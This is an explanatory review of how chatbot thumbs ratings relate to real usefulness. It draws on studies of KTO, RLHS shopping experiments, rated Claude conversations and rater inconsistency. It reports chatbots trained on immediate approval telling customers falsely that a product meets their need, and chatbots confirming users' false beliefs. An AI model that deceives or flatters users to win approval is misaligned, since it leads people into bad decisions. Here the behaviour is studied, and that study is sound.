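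Morandi and Viswanathan tested whether statistics can remove the bias. They took a public set of chatbot answers, treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, and simulated users whose readiness to vote depended on the topic and on their satisfaction. The raw share of thumbs-up was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model given rough estimates of the response rates was wrong by 4 to 13 points, while versions without those estimates were wrong by 22 to 33. Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a real system that scored 34% on raw votes and 83% after correction, but these figures come from their own earlier filing.

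They argue that operators can get the necessary knowledge from the feedback itself, by looking at how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. The invented chatbot above shows why this is difficult. It receives a thumbs-up on 0.8% of its answers and a thumbs-down on 1.0%. Those rates would result if 80% of users were satisfied and 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users left a rating. They would also result if only 50% were satisfied and the response rates were 1.6% and 2%. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs outside information, such as a survey that asks a random sample of users whether they were satisfied and gets replies from most of them.

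### The answer the user did not see

A user giving a thumbs rating sees only one answer, so they judge it against a reference point, the quality they expected. An answer above that point counts as a gain, and one below it as a loss. Suppose two users would both score an answer 7 out of 10, but one expected a 5 and the other an 8. The first may press thumbs up and the second thumbs down.

Users' expectations can also rise as chatbots improve, which could keep the share of thumbs-up flat for years while the answers get better. Hong and colleagues found that newer models scored only moderately better than older ones on their test of user experience, and they suggest that people may expect more from more capable models. Their scores are not evidence of this, because a single reward model scored old and new models by the same standard.

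The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that people can reverse their ranking of two things when they see them one at a time. He asked students what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary ($27 against $19), but those who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary ($24 against $20). Hsee explained that the number of entries is hard to judge without a comparison, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

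A chatbot's tone is like the torn cover, because a reader can judge it without a second answer. Accuracy is often more like the number of entries. A user who sees only answer A has no particular reason to doubt that the backup program is out of date. If the same user saw both answers, they would notice that the two disagree about the cause, and might realize that checking the folders would quickly show which is right. Thumbs ratings may therefore give more weight to tone than pairwise comparisons do. But people normally read one answer at a time, so a side-by-side display can draw attention to differences they wouldn't otherwise notice or care about.

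The form of the response also affects which option people favor. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles of nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safer gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one when they priced each separately. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting too little for the odds.

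This preference reversal makes it hard to infer a single decision utility from behaviour, because the ranking depends on how the researcher asks for it. Thumbs ratings and pairwise comparisons differ in what the user sees and how the user responds, so the same users could give answer A a higher share of thumbs-up than answer B but pick B when they see the two together. Neither result would be a recording error, and a developer would have to decide which kind of judgement to train on.

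### Getting the partner one asked for

A 2026 study shows how an option people did not get may affect their ratings. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner, told them which kind they had, and let them chat by text for five minutes. They analysed the ratings of 944 people across two experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6.

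Among people who talked to the AI, but not among those who talked to a human, those who got the partner they had chosen reported more empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction and a stronger wish to continue. Another language model scored the empathy in the AI's messages, and the scores did not differ between people who had asked for an AI and people who had asked for a human, so the AI had apparently been equally empathetic to both groups.

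People who ask for an AI may like AIs more. That is a simpler explanation than disappointment among those who wanted a human, who may have judged the AI against the conversation they had missed. Disappointment should also have lowered the ratings from people who wanted an AI and got a human, but they rated their partners no lower than people who had wanted a human. The researchers could randomise only which partner people got, so they can't fully separate the effect of getting one's choice from the effect of liking that kind of partner. In either case, something the user brought to the conversation affected the rating, although the scoring covered only empathy and the conversations may have differed in other ways. These were ratings of whole conversations about personal matters, and the effect may be weaker for a thumbs vote on a factual answer.

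The same experiments compared ratings with what people said they would choose next time. Among people who had wanted to talk to a human, those who talked to the AI were more satisfied than those who talked to a human. Their ratings for empathy, enjoyment and wanting to continue were not significantly higher, yet they were clearly more likely to say they would choose an AI next time. The choice was hypothetical and came straight after the chat. Even so, a developer would not have predicted it from the enjoyment ratings alone.

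### Gains and losses in the KTO objective

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a popular training method, builds a reference point into its mathematics (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It adapts prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, to answers with an up or down label. In that theory, people value an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate was that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much.

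Let *r* be the logarithm of how many times more likely the chatbot is to write a given answer than it was before this training began. The value of an example is then

- λ_D · σ(β(*r* − *z*₀)) if the answer has an up label
- λ_U · σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*)) if it has a down label

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable answers. The reference point *z*₀ is the average of *r* over the answers the chatbot now tends to write, known as the KL divergence. Training raises the average value over all examples.

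Suppose β is 0.1, *z*₀ is 2, both weights are 1, and *r* is 5 for answer A, which makes A about 148 times as likely as before. If A gets a thumbs-up, its value is σ(0.3), or 0.57. Training can raise this value by making A even more likely, but only if *r* rises more than *z*₀. This discourages the chatbot from drifting from its earlier behaviour in general and pushes it towards whatever distinguishes the approved answers.

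On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, a common method that trains on pairs. Removing the reference point lowered scores by 4.0 percentage points on a test of school mathematics and 3.6 on a test of reasoning. These results show that the formula is useful for training, but they are weak evidence about why people press buttons. In most of the experiments, the labels came from pairwise comparisons, with the winner marked desirable and the loser undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a naive assumption, since the loser may still be a good answer.

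The reference point in KTO also differs from a user's. It measures how far the chatbot has moved from an earlier version, and in practice the program estimates one value for a batch of unrelated examples. A user's expectation depends on the question, the answers they have had before and perhaps a rival chatbot. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge a gap, noting that people would rely too heavily on the outputs they had rated recently.

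The method also gives desirable and undesirable examples a weight of 1 each by default, so it does not assume that users hate a bad answer more than they like a good one. When one label is scarcer, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting the weights so that the desirable examples count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as the undesirable ones. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, each thumbs-up would get 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down. This offsets an overall tendency to complain more than praise, but it does not help if users vote more readily on some topics or give warm answers a thumbs-up more often than curt ones.

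With equal weights, an up label and a down label on the same answer push the chatbot equally in opposite directions. If ten users press thumbs up on an answer and fifteen press thumbs down, the chatbot becomes less likely to write it, even if both groups thought it equally good and the fifteen had only expected more.

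## The rating as a forecast of usefulness

A user who votes before trying the advice may still be thinking about its result. On the forecast reading, the vote measures how useful the user expects the answer to be, given what they believe after reading it. A user who gives answer A a thumbs-up can be sincere, careful and unswayed by tone but still be wrong because they don't know about the locked folder.

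Developers have more reason to want ratings to be forecasts of usefulness than reports of feeling, because a forecast is at least about the outcome. But a forecast's value depends on its accuracy, and users often have little information beyond the answer they are rating.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the forecast reading a mathematical form. They divide time into a conversation, which ends at step *k*, and a later period in which the user acts. The utility of that later period is

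*U* = Σ γ^*t* · *r*(*s_t*, *a_t*; θ), summed from *t* = *k* to *t* = *k* + *N*

Here *s_t* is the state of the world at step *t*, *a_t* is what the user does, and θ stands for the user's preferences. The reward *r* is how good that step is for someone with those preferences. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. *N* is the number of steps ahead, which must be large enough for the consequences to occur. *U* is close to what realised usefulness means for advice.

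Nobody knows *U* when the user votes, so both definitions use averages. Let *z* be the user's state of mind at the end of the conversation, including their beliefs. Let EU(*s*, *z*; θ) be the average utility if the world is in state *s* and the user acts on *z*. Then

- the foresight value is the average of EU(*s*, *z*; θ) when *s* is drawn from *b*(*s* | *z*)
- the hindsight value is the average of EU(*s*, *z*; θ) when *s* is drawn from *P*(*s* | *w*)

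The term *b*(*s* | *z*) is the probability that a user in state of mind *z* gives to the world being in state *s*. *P*(*s* | *w*) is the probability of that state under a separate model of the world, given information *w*. The developer can keep the conversation out of *w* so that nothing the chatbot told the user affects *P*(*s* | *w*). The user's state of mind appears in both definitions because the user acts on their beliefs either way. In the foresight value, those beliefs also determine how well the actions are expected to turn out.

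The hindsight value is still an estimate, and a poor world model will produce a poor estimate. It differs from a hindsight rating, which a person gives.

### Raising the forecast without improving the outcome

The failing backup script shows how far the two values can differ. Suppose a working script is worth 1 to the user, and trying either remedy takes time and effort worth 0.2. If the user follows the advice and gives it a chance *p* of working, the foresight value is *p* − 0.2. The user might give the update a 90% chance of working because answer A sounds confident, but give B's curt instruction only 40%. The hindsight values below come from a world model that includes the fact that the folder is locked.

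| Answer | User's belief that it will work | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (update the program) | 90% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| B (check the folders) | 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the chatbot adds the word "definitely" to answer A and the user's belief rises to 95%, the foresight value rises by 0.05, but the folder stays locked. A chatbot can therefore get a better forecast by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic about the same advice, and the vote looks the same in both cases. Liang and colleagues argue that training on such votes rewards a chatbot for creating unrealistic expectations.

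Persuasion can also make the forecast more accurate. If B explained why a locked folder would produce this error message, the user's confidence might rise from 40% to 80%, and the user would be more likely to do the tedious check. Persuasion is a problem when the wording raises the user's confidence whether or not the advice is right.

The foresight value also measures how well off the user expects to be, which differs from how much the answer helped. A shopper who learns that no television in a shop has the resolution they need expects to go home with nothing. After a false "yes", they would have expected to go home with a suitable television. Shoppers who rated only their prospects would rate the honest answer lower than the false one, but many people are grateful to a salesperson who saves them from a bad purchase. A thoughtful user might rate how much the answer improved their decision,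 which the definition leaves out.

A user who rates an answer an hour later, with the script running, has much more of the outcome to judge than one who rates it on reading the last line. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees *N* later steps can misjudge the difference in utility between two chatbots by at most γ^(*N*+1) · *R* / (1 − γ), where *R* is the gap between the best and worst possible reward at one step. With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the limit is 9 for a rater who sees no later steps, about 1.1 after 20 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. The result assumes that raters correctly judge whatever they have seen.

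### When users can forecast well

Users can check some answers almost at once. Someone who asked for a politer version of an email can see whether the new one is polite, and a programmer can run a short function before voting, which makes that vote a hindsight rating. Forecasts should also be fairly good when the user has tried many similar answers and learned which kinds tend to fail.

Advice about health, relationships or large purchases is harder to judge. The result may take months, other causes affect it, and the user rarely finds out what would have happened with different advice. A cold, for example, goes away even if the remedy was useless. Most people also buy things like dishwashers too rarely to learn from their mistakes.

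Much of this advice also requires users to predict their own feelings. Loewenstein and Schkade (1997) reviewed research on such predictions in *Wouldn't It Be Nice?* and judged the great majority of them reasonably accurate. People know that losing a job will feel bad and that the first days of a new one will be stressful. They make errors in particular situations, such as shopping for groceries while hungry.

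Kahneman and Snell's week-long experiment found that people could barely predict how their own liking for a food would change, but it also suggests when forecasts work. People who ate ice cream correctly expected to enjoy it less, while people who ate plain yogurt came to like it more or dislike it less. Tastes were also fairly stable, so a person who liked ice cream on the first day could safely expect to like it a week later. If this carries over to chatbots, users should forecast well when an answer suggests something that suits a settled taste, such as a film by a favourite director, and badly when it suggests something they would have to get used to, such as a new diet.

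*Predicting Hunger*, a study of how appetite affects choices made in advance, describes a shortcut people use to predict what they will want, in which they start from what they want now and adjust for expected changes. This works when tastes are stable, but people may give their present desires too much weight even when those desires are a poor guide. A user who is eager to get fit may give a thumbs-up to an exercise plan that they will hate by the second week.

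Two studies in Loewenstein and Schkade's review suggest how a chatbot's answer could mislead in this way. In the first, students chose snacks for three class sessions. Those who chose all three in advance picked more variety than those who chose each day, and later research found that people who had planned ahead regretted switching. A varied weekly menu from a chatbot may look better on the day the user rates it than on the days they eat it. In the second study, students in California and the Midwest reported equal well-being, but predicted large differences when they rated a similar student in the other region. They focused on the climate and overestimated how much it mattered to life as a whole. A user could make the same mistake after reading an answer about moving house that emphasizes sunshine.

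These studies concern feelings, so they provide little evidence about whether a user can tell that a script will run. They also don't show how much a poor forecast affects a vote, because none of the participants rated advice.

Evidence from a health chatbot is closer but weaker. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logs from a health coach to estimate the effect of always using software tools instead of never using them. Always using tools was estimated to raise an objective measure but lower satisfaction in two of four groups of users, raise both in the third, and lower both in the fourth. The researchers had to infer these effects from conversations in which the coach followed a different policy, and the margins of error on the overall scores were wide. Users also rated faster replies slightly higher, although speed is poor evidence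 that health advice will work. Replies that took under ten seconds averaged 4.25 out of 5, and those that took over thirty averaged 3.98.

### A shopping task with two ratings

Liang and colleagues compared immediate and hindsight ratings. They recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave each one a single shopping task. Each participant was given a list of products with hidden features and a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They could ask a chatbot about the feature or the price, then ask about whichever they had skipped, and then buy a product or leave. One of two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, had written the chatbot's replies in advance.

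The researchers trained one version on judgements made right after a conversation and the other on judgements made after a simulated outcome. For each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the first version and ten used the second.

After deciding, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while non-buyers received no new information. Next, everyone rated their long-term satisfaction. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

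The study also scored each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one would score 1 and the other 0.77.

| Average result | Model trained on immediate judgements | Model trained on judgements after a simulated outcome |
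|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differ by only 0.05 points, which is well within chance for groups of 100, so a developer who saw only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer either model. Yet the first model's customers did worse on average than if they had all bought nothing. Once buyers learned what they had bought, the first model's average rating fell by more than a point, while the second model's barely changed.

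For the second model, the more truthful of the two, people who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases, and the link was statistically significant. For the first model, which was trained to win immediate approval, there was no detectable link (*p* = 0.47). Liang and colleagues report only the significance levels, but if each test used all 100 people, the correlations were about 0.34 for the second model and 0.07 for the first. Immediate ratings would then account for only about 12% of the variation in how well people did with the second model, and almost none with the first.

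The first rating may have been a forecast that news about the product later corrected, or participants may have rated the chatbot's manner at first and considered the result only when the researchers asked about long-term satisfaction. The change of question can't explain the whole drop in ratings, because customers of the second model answered the same two questions and their ratings stayed level. The news must have mattered, but it is unclear whether participants were predicting it when they gave their first rating or hadn't thought about it.

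Giving the first rating may also have affected the second. Loewenstein and Schkade warn that predicting can intensify later regret or elation by making the original expectation more vivid, and that people may instead repeat an earlier prediction to avoid thinking again. They recommend asking only half the participants for a prediction. Every participant in the shopping study gave both ratings, so the size of the drop is less certain than the difference between the two models.

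The task was also simpler than most real requests for advice. The researchers supplied the requirement, and one hidden fact determined whether the purchase was a good one. Participants learned the truth within minutes from a message on the screen, without having to live with the television. They also rated the whole service on a five-point scale instead of voting on one answer.

### Simulated customers in the training

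Liang and colleagues trained both models without human ratings, using a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customer. It read conversations with two shops and picked the one whose service was more satisfactory. For each kind of task, the researchers used 10,000 of these pairwise comparisons for training and another 1,000 for checking the result.

To see whether the simulated customer behaved like a person, the researchers asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios. The model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten and matched people's actions 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few. A simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in twenty tries.

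In the simulations, training on immediate judgements had a stronger effect than the human study suggests. With another model, Llama-2-7B, and one common training method, simulated satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. In one conversation, the customer needed an 8K television. Two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, but the listing for the cheapest did not give a resolution. The chatbot claimed that the cheapest one had 8K too, and the customer bought it.

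The instructions for the simulated satisfaction ratings reserved the top score for chatbots whose information was "clear, accurate, and highly helpful", but this did not help a customer who had no way to check accuracy. Even a rater who cared only about the outcome would have made the same mistake, so the low utility need not mean that the raters cared about the wrong thing.

Judgements made after the outcome can also mislead. In another simulated conversation, a chatbot trained on such judgements told a customer that only one dishwasher, at $950, had adjustable racks, when a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the more expensive one and found that it had adjustable racks, so the outcome didn't reveal the error. A real user whose script works after three hours of reinstalling software may press thumbs up and never learn that one command would have fixed the problem.

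### Half a million rated conversations with Claude

Real thumbs ratings show a similar pattern, although they are harder to interpret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed over 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user, by which they mean that the user might come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

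A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified each conversation's potential for each kind of harm, from none to severe. Confirming a user's belief in a government plot counts as severe potential for distorting beliefs. Regularly telling a user whether they are a good person counts as moderate potential for distorting value judgements, and writing their messages to a partner can distort actions. In a separate check, more than 95% of the model's classifications were within one level of a human's.

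The researchers then calculated the share of votes that were thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share than the average for all rated conversations, for beliefs, value judgements and actions. The researchers found consistent patterns across subjects, so the result is not merely due to people rating more generously when they chat about relationships than when they ask about code.

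The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. Where users had apparently acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not theirs, the share of thumbs-up ratings was substantially below average. Many of those who had acted against their values had sent a Claude-drafted message to a partner, a relative or someone they were attracted to, and then regretted it, with "it wasn't me" a typical complaint. But where users had adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above average. Most of these users still held the belief, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships because of it.

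Treating the rating as a forecast explains this pattern well. A user who asks for a breakup message gives it a thumbs-up because they expect it to work. If the message goes badly, they learn that their forecast was wrong. A user who comes to believe in a conspiracy gets no such correction, because they interpret later events as the belief would suggest. Anthropic's summary of the research describes the same gap between how users see these conversations at the time and how they see them afterwards.

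However, the way the researchers identified harm may have produced part of the result. They often relied on expressions of regret to tell that people had acted against their own values, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. They also counted grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as evidence of a false belief, and such remarks would go with a thumbs-up almost by definition. Users who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again don't appear in either group.

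These cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the researchers found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%, and no clear case of a distorted value judgement. At those rates, 500,000 conversations would include about 90 with signs of distorted actions and 240 with signs of distorted beliefs. The rated conversations may well include more, since users chose which ones to rate.

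Sharma, McCain and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each rating as applying to a whole conversation, so they can't tell which answer prompted it. They also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They caution that people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and Anthropic adds that users probably rate unusually good or bad conversations more often than ordinary ones. The researchers therefore can't show that the distorting answers caused the extra thumbs-up.

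Users may not have been forecasting anything when they voted. If ratings reflect how an answer makes people feel, a chatbot that confirms what they already think should get high ratings, because agreement is pleasant. The researchers also raise the possibility that some people simply want someone else to decide for them. Separating these explanations would require knowing what outcome users expected when they voted, but the logs contain only the vote and the conversation. The researchers also tested whether a reward model favours such answers, and found no strong tendency either way.

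The potential for harm was concentrated in subjects that fit the earlier point about when forecasts fail. In the December sample, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A programmer usually finds out whether code works, but someone told by a chatbot that their partner is a narcissist may never learn whether it was right.

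### Liked prompts and changes in well-being

In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to write for at least 15 minutes, either about things they were grateful for or to a person they appreciated. About half had an AI helper that suggested wording. The other 199 had one that asked questions to help them reflect, and they could mark each question as helpful or unhelpful with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons much like a chatbot's.

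Only 110 of those 199 people rated any question. Bui and colleagues calculated each person's like rate, the share of their votes that were thumbs-up, and compared it with changes in their well-being from the start to the end of the session. The correlations were 0.07 for life satisfaction, 0.15 for the balance of good and bad feelings, −0.04 for gratitude and −0.09 for moral elevation, the feeling of being moved or inspired by others' goodness. None was statistically significant. The like rate did correlate with how people rated the experience of using the system, at 0.33.

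If these thumbs ratings had been good forecasts of benefit, people who liked more of the questions should have gained more from the exercise. The study found no significant correlation between the two, but with 110 people this is weak evidence that there was no link. For the balance of feelings, the data are compatible with a true correlation from about −0.04 to 0.32, and the top of that range is nearly as high as the correlation with user experience. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of this size would detect it only slightly more than half the time, and the correction for multiple tests that Bui and colleagues applied would lower that chance further.

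The ratings also varied little. The average like rate was 0.87 for people writing reflections and 0.86 for people writing letters, so many participants probably liked every question they rated. A score that is nearly the same for most people can't predict much. The study also compared people with each other, and some people press thumbs up more readily than others. A generous rater and a strict one could gain equally from the same questions. The results don't show whether the questions someone liked helped them more than the ones they disliked, which a developer training on individual answers would need to know.

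The writing exercise itself may have produced most of the gains in well-being. The study had no group that wrote without AI, and the researchers measured well-being immediately after a single session. If the questions contributed little, a participant's like rate would have been unrelated to well-being even if they had judged the questions perfectly.

When the same study compared group averages, however, higher ratings did go with greater benefit. People whose helper suggested wording rated their experience higher than people whose helper asked questions, and the balance of their feelings improved more. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a similar agreement over a longer period. After one session, 94 people who had talked to a chatbot about their breakup gave it an average of 7.92 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it, while 109 people who had only filled in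 surveys gave their app 5.80. A week later, 55.7% of the chatbot users who replied said they had gained a sudden insight, against 22.8% of the others, and the chatbot's effect on distress had lasted too.

Immediate approval can therefore coincide with later benefit, even on an emotional subject. But the breakup study compared a chatbot with a survey, which differ much more than two answers to the same question do. Ratings may show that a helpful conversation is better than a questionnaire without showing which of two plausible pieces of advice will turn out to be right.

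## Whether raters have a settled judgement to report

A vote can record a feeling, a choice or a forecast only if the user had one before pressing the button. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion only because someone asked.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on a typical question only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone answered at random. This could happen if 30% of people always gave the same answer and the other 70% answered at random, since half of the random group would match by chance, adding 35% to the 30%.

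Gradual changes of mind fit the data less well. If opinions had shifted gradually, people's 1958 answers would have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but both predicted them equally well. Converse later called the random answers *non-attitudes*. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 article that reanalysed the same interviews, rejects the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes on these issues. On its account, a person can hold an attitude and still answer differently from one interview to the next.

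### Judgements made on the spot

Other people form a judgement only when they are asked for one. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), compares them to a baseball umpire who says of his calls that "they ain't nothing till I call them". In one experiment he reviews, people adjusted pairs of options, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until both seemed equally good. When they later had to choose between the matched options, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important quality, which gave them a reason for their choice.

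Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it applies better to ratings of a chatbot's advice about surgery than to ratings of its spelling. His main evidence is preference reversals, which experimenters eventually eliminated in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Chatbot users who get many similar answers and quickly find out how each one turned out may also develop settled judgements.

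### One word with several meanings

A rater can also have a settled judgement about something other than what the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. A thumb icon comes with no stated criterion, so thumbs voters can differ even more in what they judge.

Suppose four users read both answers to the backup question on several different days, and each time have forgotten how they voted before.

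| User | Votes on A (warm, wrong) | Votes on B (curt, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Has no opinion | Up on Monday, down on Thursday | Down on Monday, up on Thursday |
| Forms an opinion on the spot | Up after a day of rude emails, down after a day of following bad advice | The reverse |
| Takes a good answer to be a kind one | Up every time | Down every time |
| Takes a good answer to be one that helps find the cause | Down every time | Up every time |

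A developer normally gets one vote per user on an answer. Three of these four people would give A a thumbs-up on a Monday full of rude emails, and their votes would look identical.

### Sorting inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling such raters apart by asking them more than once. If someone scores the same answer very differently on another day, the score may be a non-attitude, meaning a response given without a real opinion behind it. If the score changes with the wording of the question, the rater may be constructing a preference from whatever stands out. Scores that depend on the order of the options suggest a careless rater, and unrelated scores on related questions suggest a rater with no coherent position.

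The test of repeated ratings has been applied to PRISM, a public dataset. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built it by having 1,500 people chat with 21 language models and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the raters could not see, and they had no guidelines on what made an answer good.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two very similar exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. In a wider check of about 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold, the figure was 55%, but a pool that large probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

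In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical, but the scores still differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | What the score reflects | Scores from one rater | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for the same polite reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Whatever stood out at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
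| Measurement artifact | A mistake, such as not reading the answer | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is still forming | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | 1 |

These proportions do not describe ratings in general, because the researchers selected cases where the scores conflicted. They also classified the scores by content, calling a score a non-attitude when they could not think of a preference that would explain it. As a result, all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that group.

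Some of the cases may not show change over time, either. After the opening prompt, PRISM showed people two answers from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same short answer twice. One of the non-attitudes is a reply to a user's thanks for advice, which was scored 100 and 50 and probably came late in a conversation. That rater may have seen the same text twice on one screen and moved a slider to pick a winner.

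PRISM also asked for a score on every answer, however trivial. Chatbot users can ignore the thumbs buttons, and most do, so thumbs votes should less often come from people with no settled judgement.

### The same request in different words

In the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that in three of them, both prompts made the same request in different words. For these pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

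In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty. In 7.9% of cases, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points lower.

Raters' consistency varied widely by subject. Only 5.0% gave scores more than 30 points apart to two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24.2% for the reactor prompts. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor prompt that scored 0 also mentioned maximising power output, which might sound like ordinary engineering. The raters were judging the danger of a request, so the percentages can't be applied to votes on the quality of an answer.

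### What happened without the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters change the overall result. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of that person's scores

The random sets contained as many prompts as the theme, and the theme had to include at least five prompts that the person had rated. A ratio well below 1 means the person gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme, and a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference. Most people averaged below 1, so their scores were not simply random.

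The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points, though the paper's summary presents the full 13.19 points as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters.

The researchers also simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering raters by consistency flipped this label for 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, they list 17 prompts whose label changed when the panels included only the more consistent raters, and 11 when the panels included only the less consistent ones.

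The ratio is a doubtful measure of whether someone has a settled view, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. A person who scores five prompts about theft at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 may be seeing real differences, but will look less consistent than someone who gives all five 100. Strict raters also score near the top of the scale, where there is less room to vary, which may partly explain why consistent raters seemed stricter. Filtering raters by this ratio could therefore remove some of the most discerning people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

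### Consistent raters with different criteria

Even a perfect test of consistency could not show what a rater is judging. In the backup example, the user who wants kindness and the user who wants to find the cause would vote in opposite ways, yet both would pass every repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest interviewing raters and looking for questions that groups treat differently.

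In PRISM's opening survey, the qualities people called important correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular answer. Most people agreed in the survey that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should fit their values.

The explanations people give after choosing can also be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They did not notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer.

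Participants may still have had a preference when they chose. The page showed only one of the two answers, so they had to remember unfamiliar text to notice the swap, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Many pairs may also have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

### Stable judgements and weak preferences

Many judgements of answer quality are much firmer than this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers from language models, and the correlation between any two people's scores averaged 0.967. People answering at random could not agree so closely. Descriptive judgements can also be fairly stable. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw 24 of the pairs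 again after a delay, they repeated their exact score for similarity of meaning 19 times.

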